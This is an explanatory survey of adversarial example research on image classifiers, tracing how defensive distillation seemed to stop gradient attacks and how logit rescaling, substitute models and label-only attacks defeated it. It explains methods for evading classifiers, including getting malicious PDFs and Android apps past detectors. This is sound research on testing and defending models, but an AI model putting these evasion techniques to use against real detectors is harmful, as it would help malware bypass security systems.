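# The cycle of defenses and attacks in adversarial example research, with defensive distillation as the worked example

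## Adversarial examples and the attacks that use gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. In the usual illustration, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, and an attacker then adds a faint pattern of noise. The classifier now labels the photograph an ostrich, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. Malware detectors and speech recognizers have the same weakness, but most of the research concerns images, where a change is easy to measure.

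Since 2014, researchers have proposed many defenses, and others have broken most of them soon afterwards. In early 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) cited seventeen papers that had found earlier tests of defenses wrong or incomplete. Defensive distillation, an early defense that retrains a network, stopped nearly all the attacks of its day but failed against new ones in 2016. Understanding these failures requires knowing how the attacks work, because a defense can stop an attack by disrupting something it relies on without removing the adversarial examples.

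### The attacker's problem

An image classifier takes in pixel values, scaled here so that 0 is black and 1 is white, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The classifier's answer for an input x, written C(x), is the most probable class.

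The attacker looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes this answer. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the problem is roughly:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here t is a wrong class that the attacker picks in advance, which makes the attack targeted. An untargeted attack is easier because it accepts any wrong class. The condition on the pixels, known as a box constraint, ensures that the result is still a valid image. Many papers instead fix a limit ε on the size of δ and search within it for the input on which the model performs worst. The result is then not a distance but robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit.

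"Size" here means one of three norms. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in another. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. Changing 32 pixels from black (0) to white (1) instead gives 32 in L0, about 5.7 in L2 and 1 in L∞.

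None of these numbers measures what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may make all three norms large, yet nobody will see the change. The set of changes that people overlook has no sharp boundary. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that a norm limit generally covers only part of this set, so a test confined to the limit understates the risk. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms because a norm limit is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

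The norm and its limit are part of what security researchers call a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may be probabilities or just the top label. The field has borrowed Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. Under this principle, a defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, and may keep secret only something like a key, which is easy to replace if it leaks.

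### Two papers from 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They could not solve the minimization directly, because the condition C(x + δ) = t flips from false to true without any slope to follow. So they replaced it with a smooth penalty:

minimize c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with every pixel between 0 and 1

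The loss is small when the network gives class t a high probability, and the constant c sets the penalty on distance from the original picture. If c is too high, the search stays near the original and the label does not change. If it is too low, the search reaches class t but moves further from the original than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the search with different values of c to find the one that gives the successful image closest to the original. Each search uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine that follows the gradient.

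Nearly everything below depends on that gradient. It lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss changes as the pixel gets brighter. Training also computes a gradient, but it does so with respect to the network's weights and then adjusts them, whereas the attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.

The method produced adversarial examples for every network and every image the group tried. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the noisy digits were still classified correctly. Adversarial examples therefore lie in particular directions that random sampling is very unlikely to hit.

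Many of the examples also fooled networks that were not used to make them, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on a separate set of images. Researchers call this transfer. The rate varied a lot. Examples made for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time. Because of transfer, a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the target.

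The other paper came out of computer security. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published in 2013 and put online in 2017) used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past detectors that count keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but cannot safely remove them, so the search could only raise the counts. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted features, missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. Attackers who had never seen the detector, but trained a surrogate on 100 files it had labeled, did only slightly worse.

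### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Early guesses had attributed the vulnerability to the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument needs only a linear score, w · x, with one weight per pixel. Add a perturbation δ and the score shifts by w · δ. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving each pixel by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that every term in the sum is positive. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε · m · n. For a 28-by-28 image, weights of size 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, that is

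784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92

If the score is the log-odds of a two-class model, a shift of 3.92 can lower the model's probability for the right answer from 88% to 13%. If the signs had been random, the 784 terms of 0.005 would mostly have canceled, and the typical shift would have been 0.14. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of pixels, which is why high-dimensional inputs are so vulnerable. With more pixels, the total shift grows even though the change to each pixel stays the same.

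A network is not a linear function, but an attacker can treat it as one close to the starting image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x for the correct label)

One backward pass through the network supplies the gradient, and each pixel then moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. (A change of 0.25 per pixel is not invisible, though people still read the digits without difficulty.)

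The success of such a crude method was the main evidence for the linear explanation, which became widely accepted. Later measurements gave it mixed support. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test of the stricter assumption that the image and its FGSM version lie in the same linear region of the network. They lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. The two findings are compatible, because a line made of many short segments can still be nearly straight. Together they support the idea that many small changes add up, but not the claim that a network is exactly linear around each image.

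### Many small steps

A single large step relies on a gradient that is accurate only where the step begins. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured the effect of such steps on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest limit they tried, a change of 2 per pixel on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Raising the limit to 32 hardly lowered accuracy further.

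An iterative version of FGSM repeats the attack in small steps. Each step computes a fresh gradient, moves each pixel by one brightness level, and clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. When ε is 16, the attack takes 20 steps. A targeted version steps toward the class that the network rates least likely, which avoids uninteresting errors such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. This version made the network misclassify most images even when ε was fairly small.

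Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is nearly the same procedure:

x(next) = Π[ x(now) + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x(now)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. Under an L∞ limit, this is clipping. PGD differs in starting at a random point inside the limit, and an attacker can restart it many times and keep the result with the highest loss. For several images, the group ran it from 100,000 starting points each. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were almost equal, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They had no proof, and allowed that gradient methods might miss isolated points with higher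 loss.

### Changing a few pixels a lot

FGSM and PGD spread a small change over the whole image. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which keeps the L0 norm of the change low by altering only a few pixels and pushing each one to its extreme value. JSMA computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel, and uses it to build a saliency map. The map ranks pixels by how much brightening them would raise the target class's score and lower the combined score of the other classes.

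The attack picks pixels in pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose brightening pixel A raises the target score at a rate of 5 and the other classes' scores at a rate of 0.1, while brightening pixel B lowers them at rates of 0.5 and 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they raise the target score at a rate of 4.5 and lower the others at a rate of 5.9, so the pair qualifies with a rating of 4.5 × 5.9, or about 26.6. JSMA sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the label changes or it reaches the limit on changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues used the derivatives of the logits rather than those of the softmax probabilities because the softmax produced extreme values that made the map less accurate.

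"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" reports an attempt to turn 30,000 MNIST digits into each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of cases and changed on average 32 of the 784 pixels. The paper also states that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but its experiment does not support this claim. Participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, identified the digit correctly about 90% of the time when the attack had altered fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, against 95.3% for untouched digits. This shows that the digits stayed readable, but nobody asked whether the participants noticed stray white dots, and 32 pixels at full brightness on a black background can be easy to see.

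### First-order and adaptive attacks

All these attacks are first-order, meaning they search using only the gradient of some function of the model's output. L-BFGS is included because it estimates curvature from successive gradients. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats such attacks as combinations of the model's Jacobian, a loss, a saliency map (which may have no effect) and a norm. An attacker can swap any one of these parts, so a defense that stops one combination may well fail to stop another that differs only in that part.

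An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it is meant to break, and it may or may not be first-order. If a defender puts a blurring filter in front of a network, computing the gradient through the filter is adaptive, and so is choosing another loss if the filter makes the usual one useless. Running PGD on the bare network and feeding the results to the filtered one is not adaptive. Carlini and colleagues regard a test without adaptive attacks as fundamentally flawed, however strong its standard attacks, because people tuned those attacks against older defenses.

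### What a failed attack proves

If an attack brings a model's accuracy down to 30%, the model's accuracy on worst-case inputs within the attack's perturbation limit is at most 30%, because the attack has produced misclassified inputs that anyone can check. If the attack leaves accuracy at 90%, a better attack may still bring it to zero. An attack can therefore only set an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to get for a network of useful size.

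In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's true adversarial risk as its average loss on the worst input near each test image. The measured risk is its average loss on the inputs a particular attack finds, so it can never be higher than the true risk. They call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack, and it can be large. One ImageNet defense, which cleaned images with a trained denoiser, had 75% accuracy in the kind of test its designers had used but 0% under a stronger attack.

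An attack can fail because the model is robust, or because the attacker took too few steps, chose a poor step size or had no useful gradient to follow. The last problem is called gradient masking, and Biggio and colleagues ran into it in their PDF experiments. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than support vector machines because their output was almost flat away from the boundary between classes. The gradient there was close to zero, so for many files the search could not begin. The group then added a term to the objective that pulled each malicious file toward known harmless ones. This gave the search a usable gradient, and the attack evaded the same networks far more often.

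## Defensive distillation and its first results

By 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues had lowered networks' error on adversarial examples by training on them. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had added a training penalty on how quickly each layer's output changes with its input. With this penalty, attackers had to make slightly larger changes (for one MNIST network, an average distortion of 0.106 instead of 0.095), but the attack still succeeded on every image.

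Defensive distillation changes the labels and the last step of training, but not the architecture. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted from a technique for making networks smaller. They circulated it in 2015 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on May 24, 2016.

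### Distillation as compression

A large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, is often accurate but too slow to serve many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to imitate the probabilities that a large one assigns to every class. These probabilities, or soft labels, carry more information than the correct answer alone (the hard label). For example, the hard label for an image of a 2 records only that it is a 2. The large network may give one 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. From these differences, the small network can learn which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s.

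Numbers this small have almost no influence on training. To enlarge them, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ e^(zₗ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, which turns logits of 5, 2 and 1 into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. At T = 5 the same logits give 50.0%, 27.5% and 22.5%, and at T = 20 they give 37.3%, 32.1% and 30.6%. As T grows, all the probabilities approach the same value. Their order never changes, so the temperature doesn't affect which class the network picks. The small network learns from the soft labels at the same high temperature and runs at T = 1 after training.

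On the MNIST test set, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In another test, the group removed every 3 from the small network's training images. The network still learned what a 3 looks like from the soft labels of other digits, and it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the group corrected its bias against that digit.

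### One architecture, trained twice

Papernot and colleagues kept the soft labels and the temperature but dropped the compression, so both networks have the same architecture. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the images and their hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on every training image, still at temperature T, and store the probabilities as the image's new label.
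3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images with the new labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the second network into use.

Defensive distillation requires a second training run, but the finished network is as fast as an ordinary one. The defender does not have to generate adversarial examples, so the training is not tied to a particular attack. The model must have a softmax or similar output layer, because the method works by raising that layer's temperature during training.

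### Three arguments for robustness

The group's case began with the labels. With a hard label, the training loss is −log Fₜ(x), where Fₜ(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct class t. This loss reaches zero only when the probability is 1, so training pushes the network toward certainty even on ambiguous images. Suppose someone has written a 7 so badly that it resembles a 1. The hard label still demands 100% for 7, whereas the first network might give 60% to 7 and 40% to 1. If those probabilities become the label, the loss for the second network, Fᵈ, is

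−Σᵢ Fᵢ(x) · log Fᵈᵢ(x)

and it is smallest when the second network also answers 60% and 40%. The group expected such a network to fit individual images less tightly and to behave more regularly in the space around them.

The group acknowledged a difficulty with the same formula. The loss is smallest when the two networks agree exactly, so perfect training would reproduce the first network along with all its adversarial examples. They answered that real training only approximates the optimum, and that the second network did better in their experiments. This answer does not explain why an imperfect copy should be more robust than the original.

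Their next argument concerned the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that JSMA relies on. Every logit enters the softmax divided by T, so by the chain rule every derivative contains a factor of 1/T:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The group concluded from this that raising the temperature shrinks every entry in the table if the logits stay fixed. An attacker would then need to change the image more to get the same change in the output.

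The factor of 1/T is correct, but the conclusion is too general, because the probabilities Fᵢ and Fₗ also depend on T. Take a network with two classes and a pixel that changes the gap between their logits at a rate of 1. The derivative is then p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of the first class. If the gap is 3, raising T from 1 to 20 lowers the derivative from 0.045 to 0.012. If the gap is 10, the same change raises the derivative from 0.000045 to 0.012, because it moves the network from a flat part of the softmax curve to a steep part. With a gap of 10, T would have to exceed about 5,500 before the derivative fell below its value at T = 1.

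A larger gap in the argument is that the derivation describes a network running at temperature T, but the deployed network runs at T = 1, where the factor of 1/T has no effect. The group's intuition was that the low sensitivity learned in training should survive because resetting the temperature doesn't change the weights, but they admitted that "further formal analysis is needed". The derivation also holds the logits fixed, whereas training at a high temperature changes them, and this change later turned out to be why the gradients were small.

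The last argument came from learning theory. According to a known theorem, a training method generalizes to new data if it comes close to minimizing the training loss and is also stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly affects the result. At a high temperature all soft labels are nearly uniform, so replacing one image hardly alters the labels that the second network learns from. The group inferred that distilled networks generalize well, but noted that they had not strictly proved that these networks generalize better than ordinary ones. Even a strict proof would not have shown that distilled networks resist attack, because the theorem is about average loss on new images from the same source, and ordinary MNIST networks already do very well on that measure while remaining easy to attack.

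### The main experiment

The group tested the defense on two nine-layer networks. One classified MNIST digits, and the other classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Without distillation, the networks were 99.51% and 80.95% accurate.

The attack was JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. The group drew 100 random images from each test set and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it had not reached its target after changing 112 features (pixels in MNIST, or individual color values of pixels in CIFAR-10). This limit came from the earlier study by Papernot and colleagues, in which people's accuracy at reading the altered digits dropped to 71% once the attack had changed more than 112 of the 784 pixels.

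The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 2 | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

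At T = 100, only about four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded. The improvement slows at high temperatures, plausibly because, as the group suggested, the labels can hardly get any softer. On CIFAR-10, the average probability of the top class fell from 0.72 at T = 1 to 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, and with ten classes it cannot fall below 0.10.

Distillation at T = 1 gave the MNIST network little protection, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more often than without distillation. The protection therefore depended on the high temperature. The group also tried cruder soft labels, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for every other class. JSMA still succeeded in 86.00% of cases on MNIST. The group took this as evidence that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes provided the protection, but the high temperature could also explain the result. The comparison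 did not include a network trained on hard labels at a high temperature and then run at T = 1, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The defense had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20 the MNIST network classified 99.05% of the test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose slightly to 81.39%. The largest loss at any temperature was 1.37 percentage points. Carlini and Wagner (2016) reproduced these results in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They retrained the MNIST network and measured 99.4% accuracy without distillation and 99.1% with it. They also ran their own version of JSMA on networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, and the attack's success rate fell as quickly as in the original experiments.

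### One attack, from an overlapping group

The main test used only one attack, JSMA. Four of the five people who proposed the defense (Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Somesh Jha and Ananthram Swami) had also helped devise JSMA, but they had built it for ordinary networks, and nobody in the study tried to design an attack against distillation. JSMA also never reverses a choice of pixels, so it can miss adversarial examples.

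The attack also differed from the published version in one respect. Carlini and Wagner report in a footnote that the defense's authors told them they had computed the derivatives from the softmax probabilities. The original JSMA used the logits. The choice matters here because the defense works by changing the temperature of the softmax. (The logit version fails against distilled networks too, for a different reason.)

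Papernot and colleagues considered attackers who know about the defense. They argued that distillation would not start an arms race, since the existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model, and it was unclear how an attacker could use the knowledge that a network had been distilled. However, they wrote that the defense might still be vulnerable to other existing attacks, such as L-BFGS, FGSM or genetic algorithms, though they thought it would probably help against these too.

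### Tiny gradients and near-certain predictions

To check that distillation made the network less sensitive, the group measured the average size of the gradients that the attack uses on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. After distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. The group described this as a reduction by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and concluded that the network had become smoother around the test images.

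Their own derivation cannot account for a number of that size. At T = 100, the factor of 1/T would make the gradients only a hundred times smaller, and the deployed network does not even have that factor. A tiny gradient also shows only that the output is flat at the image. The label may still change a short distance away, as Biggio and colleagues had found with their PDF detectors. Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defense's creators, later accepted this reading, writing in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that the defense had destroyed the gradients the attacks needed instead of reducing the model's error.

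Another measurement fits poorly with the argument that soft labels prevent overconfidence in the deployed network. For each CIFAR-10 test image, the group recorded the probability that the network gave to its answer, or zero if the answer was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 78.05% at T = 5 and 81.06% at T = 20. Since the network trained at T = 20 classified 81.39% of the images correctly, its average confidence in its correct answers must have been about 99.6%. The group counted the higher confidence as an advantage.

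They also estimated robustness directly, as the average share of features that an attacker must change to get a wrong label. With distillation, this average rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10. These figures are based on the smallest changes that JSMA found, and a better attack might need to change far fewer features. On MNIST, 14.08% is about 110 pixels, just below the limit of 112 in the main test. If the same limit applied here, most of the searches probably ended close to it, so the figure would reflect the limit more than the network's robustness.

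### Malware and a second attack on digits

Defensive distillation helped malware detectors much less. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trained networks on more than 120,000 Android apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. Each input was a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app uses a particular system call. To keep the malware working, their attack, adapted from JSMA, could only add entries to the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. It still got up to 85% of the malicious apps past the undefended networks. Distillation lowered the rate, but Grosse and colleagues called the improvement rather small. Training on adversarial examples made most of the networks more resistant, although the result depended on the settings.

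In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a technical note dated July 19, 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested the defense on digits against a second attack, FGSM, which changes every pixel by a small amount. They used the same nine-layer MNIST network and attacked all 10,000 test images with ε set to 0.3. FGSM succeeded 88.03% of the time against the undistilled network and less than 1.5% of the time against the network distilled at T = 100. They concluded that the defense mitigates both attacks.

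The note answered the objection that the defense had been tested against only one attack, and it covered a different norm. But its evidence was less independent than it seemed, because FGSM also takes its direction from a gradient computed through the softmax. A defense that only made this gradient useless would stop both attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Papernot and McDaniel did not test an attack that avoids this problem, for example by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient.

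## Why the gradients vanished and how the first attacks got around it

Defensive distillation stopped JSMA and FGSM because it left the network with gradients too small for a computer to store. Adversarial examples still existed at nearly the same distance from the original images. Carlini and Wagner found them in July 2016 by rescaling the logits before computing the gradient. Other researchers found them by attacking a different network or without using gradients.

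### Training at a high temperature stretches the logits

During training, the network divides every logit by T before applying the softmax. Suppose a training label makes one class 0.0067 times as probable as another. Since e^(−5) is about 0.0067, the network matches this label when the two logits differ by 5 after the division. The original logits must therefore differ by 5 at T = 1 and by 500 at T = 100, and training adjusts the weights until they do.

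The last step of the defense sets T back to 1 but leaves the weights alone. The softmax now receives the full gap of 500, and the relative probability of the less likely class becomes

e^(−500) ≈ 10^(−217)

Neural networks usually use 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores the probability as zero. If an attacker brightens a pixel and the gap narrows from 500 to 499, the stored probability is zero both before and after, so the pixel seems to have no effect. Researchers call a softmax in this state saturated.

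Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages (6.4 and 457), so some images must have had much smaller logits than others. That may be why a few direct attacks on distilled networks still succeeded. Saturation also explains why distilled networks were so confident, even though soft labels were supposed to prevent overconfidence.

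In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, the soft labels became almost uniform at high temperatures, which fits this account badly. If the logits had grown in proportion to T, the labels would have stayed as sharp as at T = 1. Perhaps the first network did not train long enough for its logits to grow that much. But the same group found gradients below 10^(−40) for most CIFAR-10 images at T = 100, which implies logit gaps of roughly 90 or more. The July 2016 paper covers only MNIST, so it does not resolve the discrepancy.

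### How the gradient becomes zero

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the usual training loss, known as cross-entropy, with respect to the image:

gradient = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

y is the correct class, the sum runs over all the other classes, p is a probability, and ∇z is the gradient of a logit. The logits of a distilled network can be very sensitive to the pixels, so each ∇z may be large. But when p_y is close to 1, p_y − 1 and every p_i are close to 0, so their products with the logit gradients nearly vanish.

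FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic even a gradient of 10^(−217) would not stop it. The attack fails because computers round. With two classes and 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds p_y to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The first term then becomes zero, and the information about which pixels lower the correct class's score is lost. Beyond a gap of roughly 100, the other class's probability also becomes zero, and no gradient remains. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies rounding and underflow (the replacement of very small numbers by zero) as key reasons why attacks with this loss overestimate robustness.

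An attacker with access to the logits can restore the gradient by dividing them by 100, which turns the gap of 500 back into 5. Like any change of temperature, the division leaves every prediction the same. The attacker needs it only while searching for adversarial images, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) points out for a rescaling attack on a later defense. The finished images go to the unmodified network.

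### The attack of July 2016

Carlini and Wagner's attack appeared less than two months after the defense was presented in May. They built it from JSMA, which has two versions. The version that uses the softmax probabilities fails against a distilled network because the softmax is saturated. The version that uses the logits also fails, even though it avoids the softmax.

Their explanation is that the logit version treats all changes in the logits as equally important. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 30, the target class 10 and a third class −40. Brightening a pixel would raise the target to 20 and the third class to −20. This helps the attacker, because it halves the gap between the target and the correct class. The third class doesn't matter, since even at −20 its probability is about 10^(−22). But JSMA accepts a pixel only if the sum of the logits of all non-target classes falls.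 Here the sum rises by 20, so JSMA rejects the pixel. According to Carlini and Wagner, ordinary networks have this problem as well, and the larger logits of distilled networks magnify it.

This explanation cannot be complete. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every entry of the Jacobian by 100, which changes neither the signs of the entries nor the ranking of the pixels, so JSMA would choose the same pixels. Distillation must therefore also have changed how the logits move relative to one another.

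The modified attack uses the softmax probabilities but divides the logits by T first. It also changes one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel p with the highest value of

2 · ∂F̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂F̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

where F̂ is the rescaled softmax, t is the target class and j runs over all classes. This is simpler than it looks. The probabilities always add up to one, so their derivatives add up to zero and the second term disappears. The attack just picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. It has 784 pixels to compare at each step, whereas the original JSMA had about 307,000 pairs.

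Against a network distilled at T = 100, the attack reached its target class in 96.4% of cases (up from 0.45% in the original experiments) and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100.

On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to succeed against distilled networks, so they warned against concluding from these figures that distillation made the network easier to attack. The comparison does support their narrower conclusion that the distilled network was no more secure than the ordinary one. They advised researchers whose defense stops an attack to find out why the attack fails.

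### Attacking a substitute network

Four of the five people who proposed defensive distillation also helped to break it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who can submit images to a network and see only the label it returns. The attacker trains a substitute network on these labels and relies on adversarial examples made for the substitute to fool the target too.

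The attacker needs enough training images without sending the target a huge number of queries. The attacker starts with about 100 images, has the target label them, and trains a first substitute. For each image, the substitute's Jacobian gives the direction in which the score for that label changes fastest. The attacker moves the image a small step in that direction, adds the result to the collection, gets its label from the target, and trains the substitute again. The collection doubles each round, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. Papernot and colleagues also tried adding random noise instead of following the Jacobian, but those substitutes did not learn.

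They tested the method on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks on customers' data without revealing how. The substitute classified only 81.20% of the MNIST test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples when FGSM could change each pixel by 0.3. Another substitute, which started from 100 digits the group had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified fewer than half of the test digits correctly, but its examples fooled MetaMind's classifier almost as often (83.08%). A substitute can apparently classify poorly and still approximate the target's boundaries well enough to produce examples that fool it. With simpler substitutes and only 800 queries each, the group's examples fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

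None of these services offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to these networks, but the images it produced from a substitute fooled them at every temperature. The substitute learned only from the target's labels, which are the same whether the softmax runs at T = 1 or T = 100. It therefore never acquired the stretched logits, and its gradients remained usable.

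The group first posted the paper in February 2016, but an early version ends with the MetaMind attack and has no test of distillation. That date therefore does not show that this attack on distillation came before Carlini and Wagner's.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in the substitute paper. One way to mask gradients is to replace the network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training images and has no gradient for an attacker to follow. They objected that such a defense hides the directions in which a model is sensitive but does not remove the sensitivity. An attacker can learn those directions from another model.

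Their experiments also suggest a way to detect masking. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who sees only its labels. If the attack through a substitute succeeds more often, the direct attack is probably failing for lack of a usable gradient. The group compared the two on MNIST networks that had trained on FGSM examples:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct FGSM succeeds | FGSM through a substitute succeeds |
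|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The network trained with the smaller perturbations shows clear signs of masking, since the substitute attack succeeds more often than the direct one by almost 30 percentage points in both rows. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against very small perturbations masks gradients, while training against larger ones gives real protection. The evidence for real protection is weaker. FGSM takes a single step, so the low success rates at ε = 0.3 do not show that an attack with many steps would have failed.

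### An attack without gradients

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It uses only the network's predicted label, so it works without a gradient or a substitute model. Most attacks start at the original image and search for a wrong label, but this one starts at an image that already has a wrong label, usually random noise, and moves toward the original while keeping the label wrong.

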